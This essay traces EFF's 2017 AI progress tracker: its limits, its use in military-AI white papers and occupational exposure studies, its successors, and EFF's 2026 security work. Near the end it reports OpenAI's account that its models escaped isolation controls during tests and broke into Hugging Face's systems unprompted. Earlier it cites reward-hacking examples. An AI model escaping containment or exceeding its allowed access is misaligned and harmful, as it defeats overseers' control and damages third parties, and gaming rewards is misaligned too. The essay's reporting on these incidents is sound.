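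Brundage and colleagues immediately qualified this by noting that much of robotics had changed far less. They also warned that rapid progress on the most popular research tasks might mean less than it seemed, because researchers often choose tasks that are particularly tractable. That warning weakens EFF's statement to the Lords about a "very wide range of problems". Eckersley and Nasser took most of their results from the research literature, so the tracker was bound to overrepresent tasks on which researchers expected to make progress.

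The authors also listed signs that a task might suit the AI of the time:

- a perfect simulation of the task exists
- progress shows up quickly
- there are plentiful records of humans doing it successfully
- it requires no common sense or broad understanding of the world

Atari games, for example, have the first of these features and usually the second. The list is a rough guide, but also a start on the kind of framework that Brundage had said was missing. It helps explain why a run of records in games is weak evidence of how AI will do at work that lacks those features.

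"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously, that the field learn from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. These recommendations relied on the fact that AI was improving quickly, but not on any particular score or graph.

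The report was a policy document that used the tracker's data, but this does not show that the tracker had persuaded people with no connection to it. Brundage and Jack Clark, the third author, had supplied some of its measurements, and Owain Evans had contributed to the notebook. The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, four months before the launch. When EFF helped release the report, it drew attention to its particular concern that computers were too insecure to run important machine learning systems.

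### Military AI

In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that applied machine learning to military tasks such as analysing drone footage. EFF understood from the public record that the software would flag people or objects for humans to review, and that missile strikes would sometimes follow. In an April post it suggested that any company considering such work ask whether there could be binding international limits on military AI, whether anyone had a robust process for studying the risks before work began, whether the agency would promise not to build autonomous offensive weapons, and whether an independent board would be able to veto a project. EFF did not cite the tracker in this post, and its questions concerned law and oversight more than the state of the art.

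Google announced in June that it would not continue the work after its contract ended. Two months later, EFF published *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a white paper for military planners and defence contractors. EFF thought these readers might find the objections of Google's employees hard to understand. The paper warned them not to "buy into the AI hype while missing the warning label".

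He cited the tracker to support his statement that AI systems "already impressively outperform humans in some domains", and elsewhere linked to its results on games. Both times, he presented the scores as a concession before explaining why a general should not rely on them.

The first concession was that neural networks could identify the contents of a still photograph more accurately than people. But an enemy could fool them with markings that a human might not notice, and researchers had made a toy turtle that computer vision systems classified as a rifle. The systems also behaved unpredictably when given something missing from their training data, and usually could not detect that it was unfamiliar. A benchmark such as ImageNet measures accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary pictures, so a program can score very well and still have both weaknesses.

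Eckersley made a similar argument about games. Programs that learn by trial and error had outplayed humans at Go, chess and many Atari games, but he wrote that battlefields lack the settled rules of games. The programs were also prone to reward hacking. His examples were a simulated speedboat that circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race, and the self-destructive Road Runner player that also appears in the notebook.

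The other two dangers Eckersley described had little to do with benchmarks. One was that a hacker who learned to seize one drone might be able to seize every drone running the same software. EFF considered the other danger the greatest: automated systems on opposing sides might react to one another and start or escalate a war by accident. Eckersley compared this to the 2010 stock market crash, caused partly by a single trader's interaction with trading algorithms. Markets can generally recover from such a failure, but a military may not be able to once it has fired missiles.

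Eckersley urged militaries to use AI for tasks such as logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity, and not for choosing targets or firing weapons. He also wanted open research on making AI predictable, talks between rival militaries, and more spending on computer security. He warned against leaving humans nominally in charge while algorithms shaped their choices, a problem he had raised with Open Philanthropy three years earlier.

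He based these recommendations on the weaknesses of AI, relying on individual research papers for evidence of them. He thought it "entirely likely" that the capabilities of trial-and-error learners would continue to outpace their reliability and safety. Testing that would require measuring both, and a year earlier the tracker had contained no scores for any of its safety problems.

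## What became of the data and the aims after 2017

EFF stopped updating the tracker within months of launching it. The notebook is still online, but EFF has added "(Archived)" to its title and a note at the top saying that the project was active during 2017 and that EFF keeps the page for historical interest. Eckersley and Nasser had asked academics to cite the tracker with an open-ended date, "2017-", so they presumably expected the project to last longer.

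In 2018 Eckersley left to become the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. In its announcement, the Partnership listed measuring AI progress among his earlier work and said he remained a fellow at EFF. He died in September 2022. The updates had already stopped when he moved, and EFF's note gives no reason. His departure may be one reason nobody resumed them.

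The coalition that Eckersley and Nasser hoped would take over the project apparently never formed. The archived page lists no partner organisation and still lists an EFF contact email address. Without that coalition, the data was bound to go out of date quickly, because people had typed much of it in by hand or pasted it from tables in research papers.

### From test scores to jobs

The data was used longest in labour economics. Eckersley had suggested that measurements could inform the debate about job losses, and six months after the launch Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), researchers at Princeton and New York University, tried to use them that way. Their draft paper, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, dated 21 December, combined EFF's tracker with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

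Estimates of the share of US jobs at high risk from automation then ranged from 47%, in a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, to 9%, in a later study for the OECD. Both studies relied on expert judgments, collected by Frey and Osborne, about which tasks machines could do. Felten and colleagues wanted to start instead from records of AI progress, which EFF had just compiled.

They began by working out a rate of progress for each of the tracker's 16 categories. Within a category, they put the metrics on a common scale, used a logarithmic function of the error rate to measure how fast each had improved, and combined the results. A higher number means faster progress:

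| EFF category | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.271 |
| Image recognition | 0.230 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.189 |
| Answering questions about images | 0.149 |
| Generating images | 0.093 |
| Speech recognition | 0.081 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.018 |
| Language modelling | 0.013 |
| Translation | 0.009 |
| Seven other categories | 0 |

The zeros went to categories for which EFF had little or no information about past progress. They represented missing data, but the rest of the calculation treated them as no progress.

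Felten and colleagues next linked the categories to the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs. They based the grid of links, which they called "rudimentary", on their own best estimates and the opinions of several computer science PhD students. They used it to calculate how much AI progress had affected each ability. For each occupation, they weighted these effects by O*NET's ratings of each ability's importance and prevalence, then added them up. The totals had no natural unit, so they could only rank occupations against one another. They also did not show whether AI would replace workers or help them.

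Airline pilots ranked as the most affected, followed by physicists and surgeons. Fashion and art models ranked as the least affected, just below telemarketers.

To check the ranking, Felten and colleagues looked at which official job definitions the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to update in 2018, reasoning that a definition was more likely to need revision if AI had changed the occupation. Three of the ten most affected occupations were due for an update, and none of the ten least affected were. Across all occupations, the correlation was statistically significant but very weak, at 0.07. The scores account for about half of one percent of the variation in which definitions were changing, and a definition can go out of date for many reasons unrelated to AI. Felten and colleagues also found no significant correlation with employment and a correlation of −0.17 with wages, and they warned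 against reading much into either result.

The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), estimated which job descriptions AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015 and used the same kind of check.

Simply extending the rates of progress into the future would have been misleading. Language modelling, which means predicting the next word of a text, was near the bottom of the table, yet ChatGPT and its rivals developed from it.

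### The 2021 exposure measure

Felten and colleagues replaced their method three years later. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, introduced a measure of occupational exposure, an estimate of how far the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI can do. They kept EFF's categories and based their definitions on EFF's, but they dropped the rates of progress. The scores in the tracker now served only to pick out ten applications with recorded progress since 2010. (A footnote mentions that there had been "less activity" in EFF's project since 2017.)

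The links to human abilities came from a survey of about 2,000 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pairing of an application and an ability received a score between 0 and 1, based on their answers. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

They also replaced the total for each occupation with a weighted average. Suppose one job relies on a single ability with an exposure of 8, and another relies equally on that ability and a manual one with an exposure of 2. Adding the exposures puts the second job ahead, 10 to 8, only because it requires more abilities. Averaging them gives 8 for the first job and 5 for the second. The old method had ranked surgeons and physicists almost level, although surgeons need many kinds of physical and sensory abilities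 and physicists rely largely on cognitive ones, which are the most strongly linked to AI. The same flaw probably helped put pilots at the top of the 2017 list.

The ten applications count equally, so recognising instrumental music has the same weight as language modelling. But Felten and colleagues got largely similar results with other sets of applications, because nearly all of them relate mainly to cognitive abilities. If so, choosing EFF's categories over somebody else's made little difference.

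Other economists have used the work widely. David Autor and his co-authors used the earlier version as one of three measures in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, to identify tasks that suited the AI of the time. In *AI and Jobs*, an August 2025 study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the 2021 measure as their main one to examine whether AI was already putting people out of work. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. When they repeated the analysis with four other measures, two showed a small rise in unemployment among exposed workers relative to everyone else, of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also wrote that EFF "maintains statistics" on AI progress, although EFF had stopped doing so eight years earlier.

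In 2026, *Which jobs are at risk from AI*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, assessed a newer exposure dashboard by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and found that it broadly agreed with Felten and colleagues' measure in giving high scores to white-collar work. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, returned to the original idea of tying progress on benchmarks to O*NET's 52 abilities, this time with tests of language, reasoning and vision.

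### The objection to using exposure scores for policy

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from a Washington research organisation, accepts exposure scores as a stopgap while there is no detailed data on how workers use AI. It warns policymakers that the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". Researchers cannot yet check the scores against what happens to jobs, and if they find exposed workers doing badly, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy. Some newer scores come from asking a language model which tasks it could do, and the answers vary substantially between models.

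The last problem does not affect the 2021 measure, which used human raters, but the others do. Eckhardt and Goldschlag pointed out that exposed workers are better paid and better educated than other workers, which might explain any difference in how they fare. The most exposed occupations in their analysis include genetic counsellors and financial examiners. A government that sent retraining money to the occupations with the highest scores could end up helping people whom AI was making more productive.

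This is a fair objection to using the scores to allocate money, and it partly supports Ryan Calo's doubt about how useful such measures would be to officials. It is a weaker objection to using them in research. Eckhardt and Goldschlag needed some way to group workers before they could look for an effect, and their largely negative result was useful evidence against claims that AI was already causing mass unemployment.

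### Who tracks AI progress now

Stanford University announced its AI Index on 30 November 2017, five months after EFF launched its tracker. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science, made a similar complaint to EFF's, that people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI, as Stanford News (2017) reported. The index covered some of the same areas as the tracker, including speech recognition, question answering and computer vision, and added figures on research papers, course enrolment, start-ups and job openings. It is unclear whether the index drew on EFF's data. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the official page for the first edition, does not credit EFF, and both projects could have taken the same scores from the same papers.

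The index became a regular publication with a steering committee and an institute behind it, similar to the support Eckersley and Nasser had wanted. The closest equivalent to the tracker is a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI runs the tests itself, whereas Eckersley and Nasser copied scores from papers. According to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI publishes each model's answer to every question along with its overall score, and often adds a new model on the day of its release.

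### Two entries from the notebook

EFF had wanted to anticipate risks, and two entries in the notebook can be used to judge how well the tracker could help with that. One covered generating computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser called this "a very unsolved problem", partly because such descriptions are often ambiguous. They had found one good test, a DeepMind dataset of cards from the fantasy games *Magic: The Gathering* and *Hearthstone*. A program had to read the text on a card and write the code to make the card work in a computer version of the game.

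As of late 2026, AI agents write working software from ordinary instructions and often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They still make mistakes and misunderstand what people want, but writing software from instructions is no longer a very unsolved problem.

The other entry was finding security flaws in software, which was tagged both "safety" and "unsafe". AI systems now do this well too, and both tags have proved right. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that defenders were using generative AI to detect flaws in source code, while attackers were using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords.

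In the most striking example, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests with reduced safeguards. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and research, though nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI gave this account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which also argues that defenders have a temporary advantage and should use it quickly. That argument calls for some caution because OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to use.

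EFF is more pessimistic, at least about the near future. In *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, Quintin and McKinney (2026) wrote in October that finding severe flaws used to be expensive and require years of training, so flaws that could cripple the internet surfaced only every few years. Several surfaced in the second half of that month alone, including some in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to the anoni.net community's summary, *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), EFF expected security to worsen before it improved and urged companies that rely on free, openly shared software to help maintain it with money and staff.

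A neighbouring entry in the notebook had set out a similar aim, to get the best automated defences deployed "everywhere that matters", including on smartphones. Eckersley and Nasser called this a less pure AI problem, and their note on it breaks off mid-sentence.

So the EFF chose its questions well but had almost no data on them. The entry on security flaws had no metric. Felten and colleagues used the tracker to draw up a table in which program writing and automated hacking both had a rate of progress of zero. A reader in 2017 could have learned what to worry about from the list of problems, but the scores didn't indicate how soon.

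### EFF's work on AI in 2026

Much of EFF's recent work on AI concerns security and government power. In June 2026 its senior policy analyst, Matthew Guariglia, testified to a U.S. House subcommittee. He called AI potentially "an incredible tool for cybersecurity" in his opening statement (Guariglia, 2026), but warned that without guardrails it could amplify threats to civil liberties. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) says governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights.

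After the Hugging Face break-in, EFF turned its attention to AI companies. In September, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argued that stronger isolation and monitoring, both long-established practices, could have prevented the incident or limited the damage. It called for any new law to focus on the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from such incidents and to stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security. In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) added that developers had failed to notice most of the breaches until long afterwards. One of the breaches had affected the Australian healthcare system's website.

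This differs in emphasis from 2017, when EFF wanted to anticipate harms, because a law limited to demonstrated risks comes only after someone has demonstrated them. EFF might reply that good security practice protects against attacks nobody has predicted, and that EFF has long favoured regulating uses of AI over regulating the technology. On its current AI page, EFF still wants to start by "cutting through the hype", but by looking at who uses AI, which products they use and how.

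That work no longer appears to include measuring what AI can do. The page describes lawsuits, campaigns, transparency rules and privacy legislation, and lists no successor to the tracker. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues relied on reports by OpenAI and by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, to learn what had happened at Hugging Face.
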